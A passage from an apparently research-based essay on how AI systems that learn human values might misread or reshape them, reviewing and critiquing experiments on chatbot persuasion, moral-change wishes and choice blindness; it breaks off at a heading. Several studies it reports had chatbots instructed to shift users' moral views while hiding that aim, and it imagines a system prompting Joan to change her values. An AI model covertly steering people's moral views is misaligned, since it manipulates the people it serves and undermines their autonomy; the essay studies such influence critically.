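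A husband in Riyadh who turns down the job service could be opposed to his wife working, or he could be in favor of it and afraid of the neighbors. To put invented numbers on the second case, say he values her having a job at 3, and expects disapproval to cost him 10 times the share of neighbors who object:

value of signing up = 3 − 10 × (share he thinks object)

If he thinks 40% object, signing up is worth −1 to him and he refuses. Once he learns that only 13% do, it is worth 1.7 and he signs. A learner that fitted a reward function to his choices alone would infer that his values had reversed, although the 3 never changed. Before he heard the true number, the learner would also have kept job advertisements away from his wife. If it did this across the neighborhood, it would give every family another reason to think that nobody approves of women working.

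An AI system that learns values from behavior could easily mistake compliance for a real change. If Joan orders lentils whenever she eats with her hiking club, a system that saw only those meals would conclude that she no longer wants lamb and stop buying it for her. Seeing what she eats alone would help correct this, and so would asking her in private, provided she believes the conversation is private. If she suspects the system keeps a record her friends might see, she may give it the same answers she gives them.

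Joan can also conform to the system itself. In the virtual-reality study, students changed 26% of their judgments when they thought AI controlled the avatars and 30% when they thought people did, a difference that could be due to chance. If the system told Joan its opinion of meat before asking for hers, she might repeat that opinion back to it.

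## What does talking with an AI system do to people's moral views?

Joan might repeat the system's opinion to please it and forget it by evening, or she might still hold it weeks later. Several recent experiments help show which is more likely. Researchers measured people's views before and after they talked with a chatbot. Some teams instructed the chatbot to push for a verdict, some to argue for a principle or a policy, and one only to help people think. In every experiment, people's answers shifted right after the conversation. Part of the shift remained two weeks later in some experiments, but in one it had largely gone before the session ended.

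### When the system pushes for a verdict

Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, asked 53 young adults in Hong Kong to rate how immoral eight acts were, from 1 to 9. In one, a manager promotes a relative who does her job badly. After each rating, the participant talked with a chatbot for five minutes. For four of the acts, the researchers had instructed the chatbot to lower ratings above 5 and raise ratings below 5, without revealing that aim. For the other four, it chatted about something harmless, such as whether cats are better than dogs. After each conversation, participants rated the act again, and 47 of them rated all eight once more about two weeks later.

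When the chatbot argued for a stricter view, the average rating rose from 3.2 to 4.4, and it was 4.7 at the follow-up. That average covers only 26 people, because many had no rating below 5 for the chatbot to raise. When the chatbot argued for leniency, the average fell from 7.5 to 7.0, and it was 6.8 at the follow-up.

For an overall index of movement in the intended direction, Teng and colleagues report a small effect right after the conversation (d = 0.18) and a larger one two weeks later (d = 0.41). For the separate directions, they report effects as large as 2.27. These figures are probably a mistake. When the same people give both sets of ratings, d is the average difference divided by the standard deviation of the differences. At the follow-up, the average difference in the index was 0.128, and the test statistic implies a standard deviation of 0.413, which matches the published d.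 Dividing the first by the second gives a d of 0.31, and working back from the earlier test statistic gives 0.49 right after the conversation. The same correction reduces the effects of arguing for strictness from 1.58 and 2.27 to about 0.8 and 0.65. The corrected effects are still respectable, but they don't grow over the two weeks.

A more serious problem is that the chatbot always pushed ratings toward the middle of the scale, where they drift anyway because of regression to the mean. The overall index doesn't correct for this drift. In the moral conversations, any movement toward the middle counted as success, but in the harmless ones, rises counted as positive and falls as negative, so drift from the two ends canceled out.

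In a separate check, Teng and colleagues split the ratings from the harmless conversations into high and low. Neither group drifted during the five minutes, so the immediate effect looks real. Over the next two weeks, though, the high ratings that nobody had argued against fell, while the ratings the chatbot had already lowered stayed where they were. Teng and colleagues take this as a sign that the persuasion lasted, but it could also mean that the other ratings were falling toward the same level without any persuasion. A more useful check would compare the first rating with the last in both groups, but theirs compares only the second with the last.

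Instructing the chatbot to make some people's views more extreme would have avoided the problem, but that may be harder to do. In an experiment reported in *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes*, an AI system tried either to strengthen or to weaken people's political views. The system reduced people's confidence in their views for up to 21 days, but there was no sign that it could increase their confidence.

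Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, dealt with drift in another way, by randomly assigning 124 people to a chatbot that defended either utilitarianism or deontology, the view that some acts are wrong even when they do more good than harm. Participants discussed 20 dilemmas with the chatbot, in about 49 exchanges per person, then judged each dilemma on their own. They had judged the same dilemmas a week earlier, and did so again two weeks later.

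The researchers scored the two moral tendencies separately. Let R₁ be the share of dilemmas in which a person rejects harming someone when the harm does little good, and R₂ the share in which she rejects it when the harm does more good than bad. Then

utilitarian score = R₁ − R₂

deontological score = R₂ / (1 − utilitarian score)

Someone with R₁ = 0.9 and R₂ = 0.6 has a utilitarian score of 0.3 and a deontological score of 0.86. If R₂ later falls to 0.4, her utilitarian score rises to 0.5 while her deontological score falls only to 0.8, so one tendency can change a good deal while the other changes very little.

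Each chatbot raised the score for its own principle and left the other score about the same. Right after the conversations, the two groups differed by 0.90 standard deviations on the deontological score and 0.98 on the utilitarian one. Two weeks later these gaps had shrunk by about 40% and 25%, to 0.53 and 0.73, though Lyu and colleagues call the decay slight and take the result as a sign of internalization. The dilemmas were also the same each time, so a person who merely remembered her verdicts would get the same scores as a person who had adopted the principle. New dilemmas at the follow-up would have distinguished these two cases. In a second experiment, the conversations also affected how people evaluated social and political policies, which is some evidence that more than memory was involved.

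GPT-4o moved people toward either principle, depending on the researchers' instructions. Participants may have learned something from either chatbot, since both principles have serious arguments for them. But the two groups ended up further apart on the same 20 cases, so the conversations can't have led everyone to the better answer.

### Persuasion about policy

Many people have a settled opinion about transgender rights, whereas most have none about a manager who promotes a relative. In November 2024, Crabtree, Holbein and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Help Reduce Prejudice?*, randomly assigned 2,877 Americans to talk with GPT-4o or to have no conversation. The researchers instructed the model to increase support for transgender rights, using deep canvassing techniques and appealing to the moral values each person had endorsed in a questionnaire. After about six exchanges, support was 0.09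 to 0.29 standard deviations higher than in the control group, depending on the measure.

A week later, when only 1,155 people remained, the effects were mostly weaker, and none were statistically significant after the researchers corrected for dropout and for testing several outcomes. Dropout may have distorted the immediate results as well, since 12.2% of the people assigned to the chatbot left during the first survey, compared with 1.5% of the others. If people quit because the chatbot annoyed them, those who stayed would have been easier to persuade.

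Some effects faded more clearly than others. In the analysis with the fullest corrections, the effect on people's intentions to act, for example by signing a petition, fell from 0.23 to 0.04. The experiment's closest measure of moral judgment was agreement with statements such as that transgender people deserve the same rights as other Americans. The effect on this measure was 0.09 both times. Fewer than half the original participants took part the second time, so the later figure is too uncertain to distinguish from zero, but it isn't evidence of fading either.

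Tailoring the conversation to people's values doesn't seem to have made the effect last, though the chatbot emphasized fairness most in about nine out of ten conversations, whatever the person's own priorities. Participants whose priorities matched its emphasis warmed more to transgender people than others did at first, but not a week later.

*Durable attitude change using active processing* (Sheen, 2025), a master's thesis at the University of Waterloo, has the longest follow-up. Sheen had GPT-3.5 argue to one group that people should be free to buy and sell kidneys, while a comparison group wrote a paragraph about their own view. The first analysis included 632 Americans. Those who talked with the chatbot became more favorable to kidney sales than the comparison group (d = 0.42). The gap was 0.26 after one week, 0.14 after seven weeks and 0.13 after eighteen, but the last two were not statistically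 significant.

Sheen nonetheless concludes that the change lasted eighteen weeks, because people who had talked with the chatbot were still more favorable than at the start (4.27 on a nine-point scale, up from 3.95), while the comparison group had not changed. But a significant change in only one group doesn't show that the groups differ, and the direct comparison is the fairer test. With 350 people left in the study, a small lasting effect and no lasting effect are both quite possible.

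### A system with no side to take

All of these chatbots had a position to argue for. In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) instead instructed ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini to act as a "thinking partner" that never recommended anything or promoted a value. Their 200 American participants read three real dilemmas and wrote advice for each. In one, a person is offered a better-paid job in another city, but their partner likes the city where they live now. After each dilemma, participants filled in part of a questionnaire based on Schwartz's values. They had no help with the first and third dilemmas. For the second, 150 talked with one of the chatbots and 50 read a fixed AI-written summary of the considerations.

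Compared with reading the summary, talking with a chatbot moved people's priorities toward personal concerns, such as achievement and independence, and away from social ones, such as tradition and care for others. The shift was 0.31 to 0.43 points on a six-point scale, depending on the chatbot (d = 0.37 to 0.51). It happened mostly because people gave more weight to achievement and power. They said they cared about others nearly as much as before.

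By the third dilemma, minutes later, the difference between talkers and readers was close to zero. About a third of the narrowing came from the readers, whose priorities were drifting toward personal concerns anyway.

Nobody chose the direction of the shift. Rahman and colleagues suspect that it reflects values common in the Western societies that shaped the models, which would explain why all three chatbots had much the same effect, but the evidence for this is indirect. The difference in time is another possible explanation. The conversations took almost four minutes longer than the reading, and spending more time on someone's job offer could by itself make ambition seem more important.

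### Reasons or just the recommendation

Joan may change her answer after such a conversation because she finds what the system told her convincing on its merits, or simply because she trusts the system. Landes, Francis and Everett (2026), in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, tried to separate these possibilities in three British experiments. The experiments used everyday conflicts between self-interest and consideration for others. In one conflict, a person agrees to sell an old laptop to an uncle for $200, then finds that it would sell for $300 online. Participants marked on a 100-point scale what the person should do.

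In the first experiment, 189 people read advice that GPT-4o had written but that was attributed either to ChatGPT or to a man with a doctorate in philosophy. They rated the philosopher as more reliable, but the advice influenced them equally in both cases. In the second, 490 people first put their own questions to a chatbot that gave either sensible or ridiculous answers. The ridiculous chatbot advised one person whose teammates were not doing their share to hold daily interpretive dance sessions. People thought much less of this chatbot, yet its later advice about the dilemma influenced them about as much as the same advice from the sensible one, whether the advice favored the selfish or the generous option.

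Taking advice on trust is reasonable when the adviser has a good record, so these people either weren't taking it on trust or were doing so without a good basis. The third experiment, with 663 people, was meant to settle which. The chatbot always recommended the selfish option, but the researchers varied the support it gave:

- With good reasons, people moved about 10 points toward the recommendation. (This figure follows from the combined average for this group and the next.)
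- With no reasons, only a restatement of the dilemma, they moved 7 points toward it.
- With absurd reasons, for instance that laptops may become sentient and resent a low price, they moved 7 points away from it.

The difference between giving good reasons and giving none was not statistically significant. Landes and colleagues conclude that people defer to advice case by case, as long as it seems good enough. They cite a similar result from Krügel and colleagues, who found that ChatGPT's advice on a sacrificial dilemma was no more persuasive with a justification than without one.

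Unlike the studies of meat ethics, this experiment tested a bad argument, and people did respond to how bad it was. But the evidence for deference is weaker than it looks. The researchers chose their sample size to detect a gap of about 9 points in people's final answers. Comparing each person's answers before and after makes the test more sensitive, but it could still have missed a real difference of 3 points. The version without reasons also recommended selling the laptop "for more money" and repeated both prices, so readers could easily work out the main reason themselves.

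The absurd reasons show only that people reject nonsense, and Landes and colleagues had not predicted that such reasons would backfire. Bad arguments that sound sensible would be a harder test, and a persuasive system is more likely to produce those.

### Why some changes last longer than others

| Study | What the system had to do | Effect right after (d) | Later effect (d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lyu and colleagues | Argue from one moral principle | 0.90 and 0.98 | 0.53 and 0.73 at two weeks |
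| Teng and colleagues | Move ratings toward the middle | 0.49 (recalculated) | 0.31 at two weeks (recalculated) |
| Sheen | Argue for legal kidney sales | 0.42 | 0.26 at one week; 0.13 at eighteen weeks, not significant |
| Crabtree and colleagues | Increase support for transgender rights | 0.09 to 0.29 | Not reliably above zero at one week |
| Rahman and colleagues | Help people think, without advising | 0.37 to 0.51 | About zero by the next task |

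The first and last rows differ strikingly, although the rows aren't strictly comparable because the researchers measured different things and calculated d in different ways.

The results may differ partly because the researchers asked different kinds of question. Lyu and Teng and their colleagues asked again about the cases people had discussed, so people could answer by remembering a verdict. Rahman and colleagues asked about general values after a new dilemma, so remembering the old verdict didn't help. They suggest that a conversation makes some values more prominent for a while without changing how much a person cares about them in general. This fits the evidence from the panel studies that people have settled dispositions. Researchers could test directly whether the kind of question matters by asking the same people both kinds before a conversation and again weeks later.

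Teng and colleagues suggest that AI influence may last longer than human influence, noting that conformity to other people's ratings of faces lasted no more than three days. But the students who rated the faces may simply have forgotten those ratings, and a five-minute conversation about a bad manager is much easier to remember, whether it is with an AI or a person.

What people hear afterwards probably matters too. Americans heard a great deal about transgender rights around the 2024 election, while hardly anyone in Hong Kong would have come across a campaign about nepotism. But familiarity alone doesn't seem to make views harder to change. In a second experiment with 867 people, Sheen found that GPT-4o changed views on free trade about as much as views on kidney sales, a less familiar subject, at least right after the conversation.

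Sheen attributes the lasting change to active processing: people who have to answer back think harder about an argument than people who only read it, and so keep the view longer. But participants in the chatbot studies by Crabtree and colleagues and by Rahman and colleagues also had to answer back, and most of those effects faded. Sheen also found that people who vividly remembered the conversation had changed more, while accurately remembering the argument made no difference. If the change lasted because people had thought the argument through, one would expect the opposite.

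Chance may account for some of the contrast. The two experiments with the largest lasting effects had only 53 and 124 participants. Small experiments tend to reach statistical significance only when they overestimate the effect, so larger replications will probably find smaller effects.

### Whether people notice

Participants found the persuasive chatbot and the harmless one equally likable and equally convincing, and Teng and colleagues conclude from this that they were unaware of the influence. That inference is weak, because people can notice that someone is trying to persuade them and still like that person. The researchers also did not ask participants whether the chatbot had been trying to change their minds. Many may well have missed it, since the chatbot was instructed to hide which way it was pushing them.

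An AI system can persuade people even when they notice it trying. In the transgender rights experiment, the chatbot announced its subject in its first message and argued openly, and support still rose.

People can also know that a system is arguing for something without knowing how much their own views have changed. Participants in the thinking-partner experiment rated their chatbot on seven qualities, including trustworthiness and intelligence, but these ratings did not reliably predict whose priorities had shifted. In the third experiment by Landes and colleagues, people who read good reasons were more likely to say that the advice had made them rethink than people who read none, although the two groups had moved by similar amounts. Participants in all three groups mostly said, to about the same degree, that the chatbot had not affected their answer, even though one group had moved in the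 opposite direction from the others.

Warning people about an AI system's bias may not do much to stop it from changing their views. Rahman and colleagues cite an experiment in which people wrote with an AI assistant that favored one side of a debate. The participants' attitudes moved toward that side, most didn't notice, and warning them about the bias did not reduce the effect.

An AI system therefore can't tell whether it has influenced Joan just by asking her. Rahman and colleagues recommend recording a person's values before the conversation, or measuring them again after a delay. Suppose Joan talks over a job offer with the system and afterwards ranks ambition above friendship. If she has returned to her old ranking a week later, the system would have been wrong to start planning around the new one. If she still holds the new ranking, the earlier record will show that she changed, but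 not whether she would have changed without the conversation.

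## Which changes in their own values do people want?

An earlier record of Joan's values would be more useful if it included the changes she hoped for, because we could then tell whether she had moved in a direction she wanted, as well as how far. Psychologists have asked thousands of people about such hopes, mostly by having them rate their own personality traits. These answers are the most direct measurements we have of meta-preferences before a change, although a trait isn't quite a value. Someone who wants to be more honest may already value honesty as much as she wants to, and only want to tell fewer lies.

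### A low priority

In *Do People Want to Be More Moral?*, Sun and Goodwin (2020) asked 800 participants how much they wanted to change on a range of traits, and asked 958 people who knew them well how they wanted the participants to change. Both groups wanted less change in traits such as honesty, compassion and fairness than in traits such as anxiety, sociability and productivity, even after Sun and Goodwin controlled for the participants' existing ratings on each trait.

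*When deciding how to improve our personalities* (Reynolds, 2020) gives figures for one of the two samples. In that sample, 48% of participants included becoming less anxious in their top three goals, and 44% included becoming less depressed. Only 9% included becoming more compassionate, and 3% becoming more moral in general. Participants chose from 21 goals, so each goal would have made the top three 14% of the time if people had picked at random.

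People may have little desire for a change without objecting to it. Participants answered on a scale from −2 (much less of the trait) to +2 (much more), and a person who chose 0 for compassion might have been pleased, indifferent or appalled to find herself becoming more compassionate. To learn which changes she would mind, an AI system would have to ask her separately.

Older and larger samples gave similar answers. Gander and Wagner (2023), in *Which positive personality traits do people want to change?*, asked 2,792 German speakers and 6,787 English speakers about 24 good qualities. On average, people wanted more of all 24, but they were less keen to increase their kindness, fairness, honesty and forgiveness than most of the others. The more closely a quality was linked to well-being, the more strongly people wanted to increase it, while its moral value made no difference.

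Among the German speakers, 1,018 could each choose one quality to work on for eight weeks, from the five they most wanted to increase. Of these, 16% chose self-regulation, 1% chose kindness and less than 1% chose fairness. They had signed up for a program that promised to increase their well-being, so they may not have been thinking of moral improvement. But the English speakers hadn't signed up for any program, and their wishes followed much the same order.

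People mostly wanted more of the qualities they lacked. Spirituality was the exception, since people who wanted more of it tended to have it already. Some wishes about values may work the same way, because a person who doesn't care about something has little reason to want to care about it.

In four British studies, *What's In It for Me?* (2025) tested several explanations for why morality ranks so low. People saw fewer faults in their morals than in the rest of their character, and they expected other improvements to do more for their happiness and their goals. The second reason makes sense, since a person who becomes less anxious feels the benefit herself, whereas much of the benefit of her honesty goes to other people. People didn't think moral traits were harder to change than other traits.

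### Good enough already

The first reason, that people see few moral faults in themselves, could be self-flattery. In *I'm Morally Good Enough Already, Thanks!*, Schwitzgebel (2019) suspects that people do flatter themselves this way, and that most aim to be morally mediocre. In Sun and Goodwin's two samples, participants' ratings of their own morality correlated only 0.15 and 0.10 with ratings by their friends and relatives, compared with 0.5 to 0.7 for most non-moral traits. The participants who rated their own morality highest were also the least interested in improving it.

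The participants' friends, though, rated them higher than they rated themselves, at about 4.5 out of 5 compared with 4.0, which is the opposite of what we would expect if people were simply flattering themselves. The friends also put moral improvement near the bottom of the list. But the participants had chosen these friends, who may have been generous. Ratings that bunch near the top of a scale also can't correlate strongly with anything, which would explain some of the disagreement. So there is better evidence that people misjudge their own morals than that they overrate them.

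Even if the only problem were that people misjudge themselves, these wishes would still be less useful. Sun and Goodwin found that people's wishes for moral change depended less on their current traits than their wishes for other changes did. Part of the reason may be that admitting a moral fault is unpleasant. Leach and Iyer (2023) argue that people's wish to see themselves as good and consistent can be stronger than their wish to improve. A person who tells a system that she doesn't need to become fairer may not realize that she does.

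### When the question is about morality

Sun, Wilt and colleagues (2023), in *How and Why People Want to Be More Moral*, asked 1,818 people to describe one change they could make to become more moral. Most often, people wanted to be more compassionate. The next most common wishes were to be less reactive and more honest, according to Kara-Yakoubian (2023), in *New study provides insights on people’s motivations to be moral*.

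Joan's wish to care more about animals is therefore a common kind of wish. But the question assumed people had some moral change worth naming, and when they chose among compassion and 20 other goals, only 9% put compassion in their top three. Kara-Yakoubian also points out that the researchers asked about changes people might make, not changes they were already working on. Many of the answers may have been passing thoughts, which shouldn't lead an AI to do something as drastic as emptying someone's fridge.

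The best predictor of how motivated people felt was how much they expected the change to improve their own well-being. Washington University in St. Louis' *Motivations for taking the moral high ground* reports that nearly half of the participants in one of the two studies said they were most motivated to change for their own sake, and 16% for the sake of their immediate family. This is some evidence that people weren't only trying to impress the researchers, because someone who wanted to look good would more likely have claimed to be thinking of others. But it doesn't show that self-interest produced the wish to change, since someone who already wants to be kinder may readily persuade herself that kindness will make her happy.

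### Wanting a different opinion

Psychologists have also asked people whether they would like to have a different attitude, meaning how favorably they see something. This is closer to Frankfurt's idea, and *Prevalence, antecedents and consequences of actual‒desired attitude discrepancies* (Wheeler and DeMarree, 2019) cites him. The subjects have included abortion, nuclear power, exercise and Walmart. On a typical subject, nearly half of people wanted a different attitude. The share ranged from 16% for nudity to 77% for college students' attitudes to exams.

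Many of these wishes are probably mild. DeMarree, Wheeler and colleagues (2014), in *Wanting other attitudes*, asked 133 Stanford students about exercise. Half wanted a different attitude, and all but two of those wanted to like exercise more. Judging from the whole group's average, the students who wanted a change averaged about 2.7 when asked how much more, on a scale from 1 (slightly) to 9 (extremely). The question included a statement that even small differences were important, which may have encouraged some students to report trivial ones.

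Even so, people whose actual and desired attitudes were further apart felt more torn, and their actual attitudes predicted their intentions less well. If that applies to moral questions, an AI system that infers values from choices will do worst with people like Joan, who wish they felt differently.

These studies also show how social approval can influence a meta-preference. Researchers usually ask for two desired attitudes, the one a person would like to have and the one she thinks she ought to have. They often average the two, because people who would like to change an attitude mostly also think they ought to. Averaging does little harm when predicting how much coffee someone drinks, but it hides the difference between what people want and what they feel obliged to want. Wheeler and DeMarree describe a liberal Catholic whose politics and religion call for opposite views of abortion. When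 she says that she ought to oppose it more, she could be reporting her own conscience or what her parish expects of her. She may be complying with her parish about what she wants to believe, just as the men in Riyadh complied with their neighbors about women's work.

### Whether the wishes come true

People who want to change tend to change, but not by much. *Change goals robustly predict trait growth* (2020) compared people who strongly wanted to change a trait with people whose wish to change it was average. Over 16 weeks, the first group's extraversion and emotional stability increased by about 0.16 standard deviations more than the second group's. For agreeableness, the broad trait that includes kindness and cooperation, the difference was only about 0.05, which would put 52% of the first group above the second group's average.

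*Moral Migration* (2020) comes closest to tracking what happens when people want to change their values. Researchers asked 414 volunteers whether they wanted to become more empathic, then questioned them every week for 15 weeks. Most wanted to feel more concern for others and, even more, to get better at seeing things from other people's points of view. People who wanted these changes became more empathic faster than people who didn't. Their moral concerns also shifted toward care and fairness, which American liberals tend to emphasize over loyalty and authority.

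Regression to the mean could explain part of the first result, if people who happened to rate their empathy low one day also said they wanted more of it. But the resulting rise should come almost entirely in the first week or two, so steady growth over 15 weeks is harder to explain this way. A bigger problem is that nobody assigned the wishes at random, so a new job in a hospital, for example, could make someone both want to be more empathic and become so. The volunteers also rated themselves, and having told the researchers what they hoped to become may have influenced their answers.

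If the wish did cause the drift in moral concerns, the volunteers may not have had that effect in mind. The drift surprised even William Chopik, one of the researchers, who told MSUToday (2020) that empathy "opens up a lot of doors" to other changes, including in how people think about morality. A conservative might be glad to understand other people better but dismayed that loyalty now matters less to her. Her prior endorsement would cover only the first change.

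Wanting a different opinion of someone can also change that opinion within minutes. In *Desired attitudes guide actual attitude change* (Vaughan-Johnston, Fabrigar and colleagues, 2023), students read an interview with an invented politician and listed good and bad things about her. They then learned whether she shared their politics, and rated how much they liked her and how much they wanted to. After thinking over their earlier lists, with no new information, they rated her again. Among students who had first liked her equally, each extra point of wanting to like her, on a nine-point scale, went with a second rating 0.15 points higher in a Canadian sample and 0.08 points higher in an American one. The American result was no longer statistically significant once the researchers excluded the more than one-third of that sample who had failed or skipped an attention check.

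Measurement error could also explain this, because the students rated their liking on a single question just before they reflected. Suppose two students both answer 6, but one really feels 6.4 and the other 5.6. The first will probably also say that she wants to like the politician more, and will probably give the higher rating next time, even if her wanting had no effect. Vaughan-Johnston and colleagues found the same pattern with other materials, including a painting by an artist described as either for or against fascism, but repeating the design doesn't remove this problem.

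Wheeler and DeMarree describe one way that wanting to hold a view could lead someone to hold it. People read about two invented studies, one suggesting that the death penalty reduces crime and one suggesting that it doesn't. The more they wanted to favor the death penalty, whatever they currently thought of it, the more convincing they found the study that supported it. If Joan came to care about animals this way, she would have reached the view she hoped for by being less critical of the evidence for it. She would be furious if somebody else had doctored the footage, and it isn't obvious that she should mind less about doing something similar to herself.

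### Producing the wish

All these people either already had their wishes or formed them from a fact about a politician or a painter. The psychologist Milton Rokeach found a way to make people dissatisfied with their own values, which he called self-confrontation and described in *The Nature of Human Values* (1973). Students ranked 18 values by importance. Rokeach then showed them that students at their university had, on average, ranked freedom first and equality eleventh, and suggested that those students cared more about their own freedom than about other people's. Each student could check her own ranking to see whether this applied to her.

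Students who had gone through this ranked equality higher than a comparison group did, and the difference lasted more than a year. They were also more likely to respond to a letter inviting them to join the NAACP, the civil rights organization. Rokeach proposed that people change their values when they notice a conflict with their picture of themselves, in this case as fair-minded. On this account, the method relies on the students already wanting to be decent people.

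But the remark about freedom was also an interpretation, and a debatable one. A student could rank equality eleventh because she thought freedom for everyone would do more for the poor. She could tell from the remark which answer the experimenter admired, so social approval may partly explain the change. An AI system could easily do the same to Joan by pointing out that she calls herself kind and eats lamb. She might then ask the system to help her change. Her request would come before the change, but the system would have prompted it.

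### Not with a pill

People are more particular about how they change when the trait is a moral one. Riis, Simmons and Goodwin (2008), in *Preferences for Enhancement Pharmaceuticals*, asked healthy young adults which traits they would take a drug to improve. Participants were much more reluctant to improve traits they considered fundamental to who they were. Mind Hacks' *Fearing pharmaceutical modifications* (2008) lists empathy and kindness as the most fundamental of 19 traits, and reflexes and rote memory as the least. The most common reason for refusing a pill was that it would "fundamentally change who I am", according to Medical Xpress' *Healthy people and enhancement drugs* (2008).

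Commenters on the blog Overcoming Bias raised other possible reasons. One suggested that saying you want more kindness means admitting you have too little. Another worried that a drug would make people kinder in every encounter, even where they were already as kind as they should be. To this commenter, becoming more sensitive to when kindness was called for sounded like "a great idea". That is a sensible thing to want, but a rating of "more kindness" can't express it.

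*Public attitudes towards moral enhancement. Evidence that means matter morally* (Specker, Schermer and Reiner, 2017) compared support for two ways of increasing empathy. The study asked 293 Americans to imagine a 13-year-old bully whose school offered a four-week program to increase empathy. Some participants read that the program was a daily pill, and others read that it was a daily video game. The researchers described the two as equally safe and effective. On a 100-point scale, support was 42 points lower for the pill than for the game (d = 1.38), and participants' willingness to use it themselves was 39 points lower.

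This looks like a strong preference about process, like Joan's about manipulation, but many participants weren't comparing two routes to the same result. They didn't believe that the pill was as safe or effective as the game, despite what the researchers had told them. Others objected that a pill was superficial and didn't address the causes of the bullying. Specker and colleagues think that people may want the child to understand why bullying is wrong. But participants mostly weren't bothered by a game that raised his empathy without teaching him anything, as they should have been if that were the reason.

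A preference about process can also depend on how somebody describes the process. Riis and colleagues tested advertising slogans that presented a drug as either enhancing or enabling a person's fundamental self. When the slogan was about enabling, people became more interested in changing a fundamental trait and no longer preferred to change less fundamental ones. If a system asked Joan's permission to make her more compassionate, she might say no to an offer to improve her and yes to an offer to bring out the person she really was, even though the change would be the same. She might not be able to say which answer reflected what she wanted.

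## Which changes do people endorse afterwards, and what does that show?

We could also wait until Joan has changed and then ask whether she is glad. Most of the evidence on this kind of later endorsement is indirect, and much of it comes from research on how people explain and remember their own views. A direct study would involve asking people whether they would welcome a particular change, letting it happen, and then asking them again. The experiments on ethics classes, canvassing, mixed teams and chatbots were designed for other purposes. They measured how far people's answers moved, but not whether the people whose answers moved approved of the change.

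### How people explain a change of mind

Many Americans have changed their minds about same-sex marriage. In a survey of 1,501 adults reported in Pew Research Center's *Growing Support for Gay Marriage* (2013), 49% supported it and 44% opposed it. Ten years earlier, 33% had supported it. In the 2013 survey, 14% said they had changed their minds and now supported it. When Pew asked these people why, 32% said they knew someone gay, 25% said they had thought about it more or grown older, 18% said people should be free to choose what makes them happy, and 18% said the world had changed and this kind of shift was inevitable.

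Pew didn't ask whether they were glad to have changed. People who mentioned freedom probably were, since they gave a moral reason for their new view. Those who called the shift inevitable may only have been resigned to it. Some supporters were also torn. In the whole sample, 28% said both that same-sex couples should have the same legal rights as other couples and that same-sex marriage went against their own religious beliefs. The 46% of this group who supported same-sex marriage made up about a quarter of all supporters. Some of them may have wished their politics and religion agreed, but the survey doesn't show which one they would have preferred to change.

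The 14% figure also depends on people remembering what they used to think, because anyone who had forgotten opposing same-sex marriage would say they had always supported it. As a rough check, Pew's totals imply that support among adults born before 1980 rose from about 31% in 2003 to 41% in 2013. If 28% of these older supporters said they had changed their minds, the same share as among all supporters, then about 30% of older adults claimed to have supported it all along, close to the 31% who supported it in 2003. Many people could still have misremembered if their errors canceled out. The ten-year public argument about marriage probably made it easier for people to remember which side they had been on.

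### Defending an answer you never gave

People can give sincere reasons for a moral view they didn't hold a few minutes earlier. Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) showed this with a magic trick in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*. They asked 160 people in a Swedish park to rate 12 moral statements from 1 (completely disagree) to 9 (completely agree). Some people rated general principles, while others rated current issues, such as whether governments should be forbidden to monitor e-mail on a large scale to fight crime and terrorism.

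The statements were on a lightly glued slip of paper, which came off when the person turned the page and revealed statements with the opposite meaning. The ratings stayed in place, so a person who had strongly agreed that governments should be forbidden to monitor e-mail now appeared to agree just as strongly that they should be permitted to. The experimenter then asked each person to read three statements aloud, two of which had been reversed, and explain the ratings.

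Psychologists call the failure to notice such a switch "choice blindness". In this experiment, 69% of people accepted at least one reversed answer and reported no suspicion about it afterwards, even when the experimenter showed them the trick. Three raters who did not know the original answers read transcripts of the explanations and judged that 53% of participants had argued unequivocally for the opposite of their original view at least once. People who said they held strong moral opinions were no better at noticing. People noticed more often when their original rating had been extreme, but even when it was 1 or 9, they left the reversal uncorrected 31% of the time.

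People probably defended the reversed views because most adults know decent arguments on both sides of a subject like surveillance and can produce whichever ones fit the answer in front of them. This seems more likely than politeness. Although the experimenter restated each reversed view and asked the person to confirm it, Hall and colleagues had told people that there was no time limit and that nobody would judge their opinions, and it is easy to say that one misread a form. If most people can argue either side, being able to defend an answer is weak evidence that someone held it before being asked to defend it.

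Political opinions seem to be at least as easy to reverse. In *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong*, Hall, Strandberg and colleagues (2013) altered voters' answers on election issues in Sweden, and the voters detected no more than 22% of the changes.

The researchers in the park revealed the trick straight away, so their experiment can't show whether the new views would have lasted. Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018) tested whether such changes last in *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*. They asked 140 people, recruited on a university campus, to rate political statements about subjects such as schools and the environment on a tablet. Software then moved two of each person's answers to the other side of the scale. Participants accepted about half of these reversals as their own answers and corrected the rest. They rated the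 same statements again on paper a few minutes later, and once more after about a week.

| What happened to the answer | On the opposite side minutes later | On the opposite side a week later |
|---|---|---|
| Software reversed it and the person accepted it | 73% | 41% |
| Software reversed it and the person corrected it | 10% | 10% |
| Software left it alone | 11% | 12% |

The 41% may exaggerate the effect, because people mostly accepted reversals of answers they were less sure about, and some of those answers might have changed anyway. Comparing all the reversed answers with all those left alone is fairer, because the software chose at random which to reverse. A week later, about 26% of the reversed answers were on the opposite side, compared with 12% of the others. The trick seems to have changed about one in seven of the reversed answers for at least a week, although the researchers gave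 no arguments for the new position.

Half the participants also had to explain their answers aloud. Minutes later, those who had accepted a reversal and explained it had moved about 10 points further on the 100-point scale than those who had only confirmed it. A second experiment with 232 people replicated the main results. Making up reasons for a view can apparently help a person adopt it.

These results are only indirect evidence about moral change, because someone can change her answer about school funding without changing her values. But they show a problem with asking people afterwards whether they endorse a change. If Strandberg and colleagues had asked these people whether they approved of having changed their minds, many would presumably have denied changing them. If Joan doesn't know that her view of farming has changed, asking whether she endorses the change only shows whether she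 agrees with her current view.

Her memory may not help her much either. *Self-delivered misinformation* describes a similar trick, in which experimenters altered people's answers about an event they had witnessed. When people didn't notice an alteration, their answer in a later memory questionnaire had moved towards it 68% of the time. Only 19% of unaltered answers changed. The study tested memory for an event, not for a moral view, but a person who misremembers her former view in this way can't accurately compare it with her new one.

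People may still be less sure of a view someone has planted. In *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, a study in Argentina, people were less confident about altered answers even when they hadn't noticed the alteration, and their voting intentions did not shift. An AI system might therefore learn more by asking Joan how sure she is of a view than whether she agrees with it.

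### A worse former self

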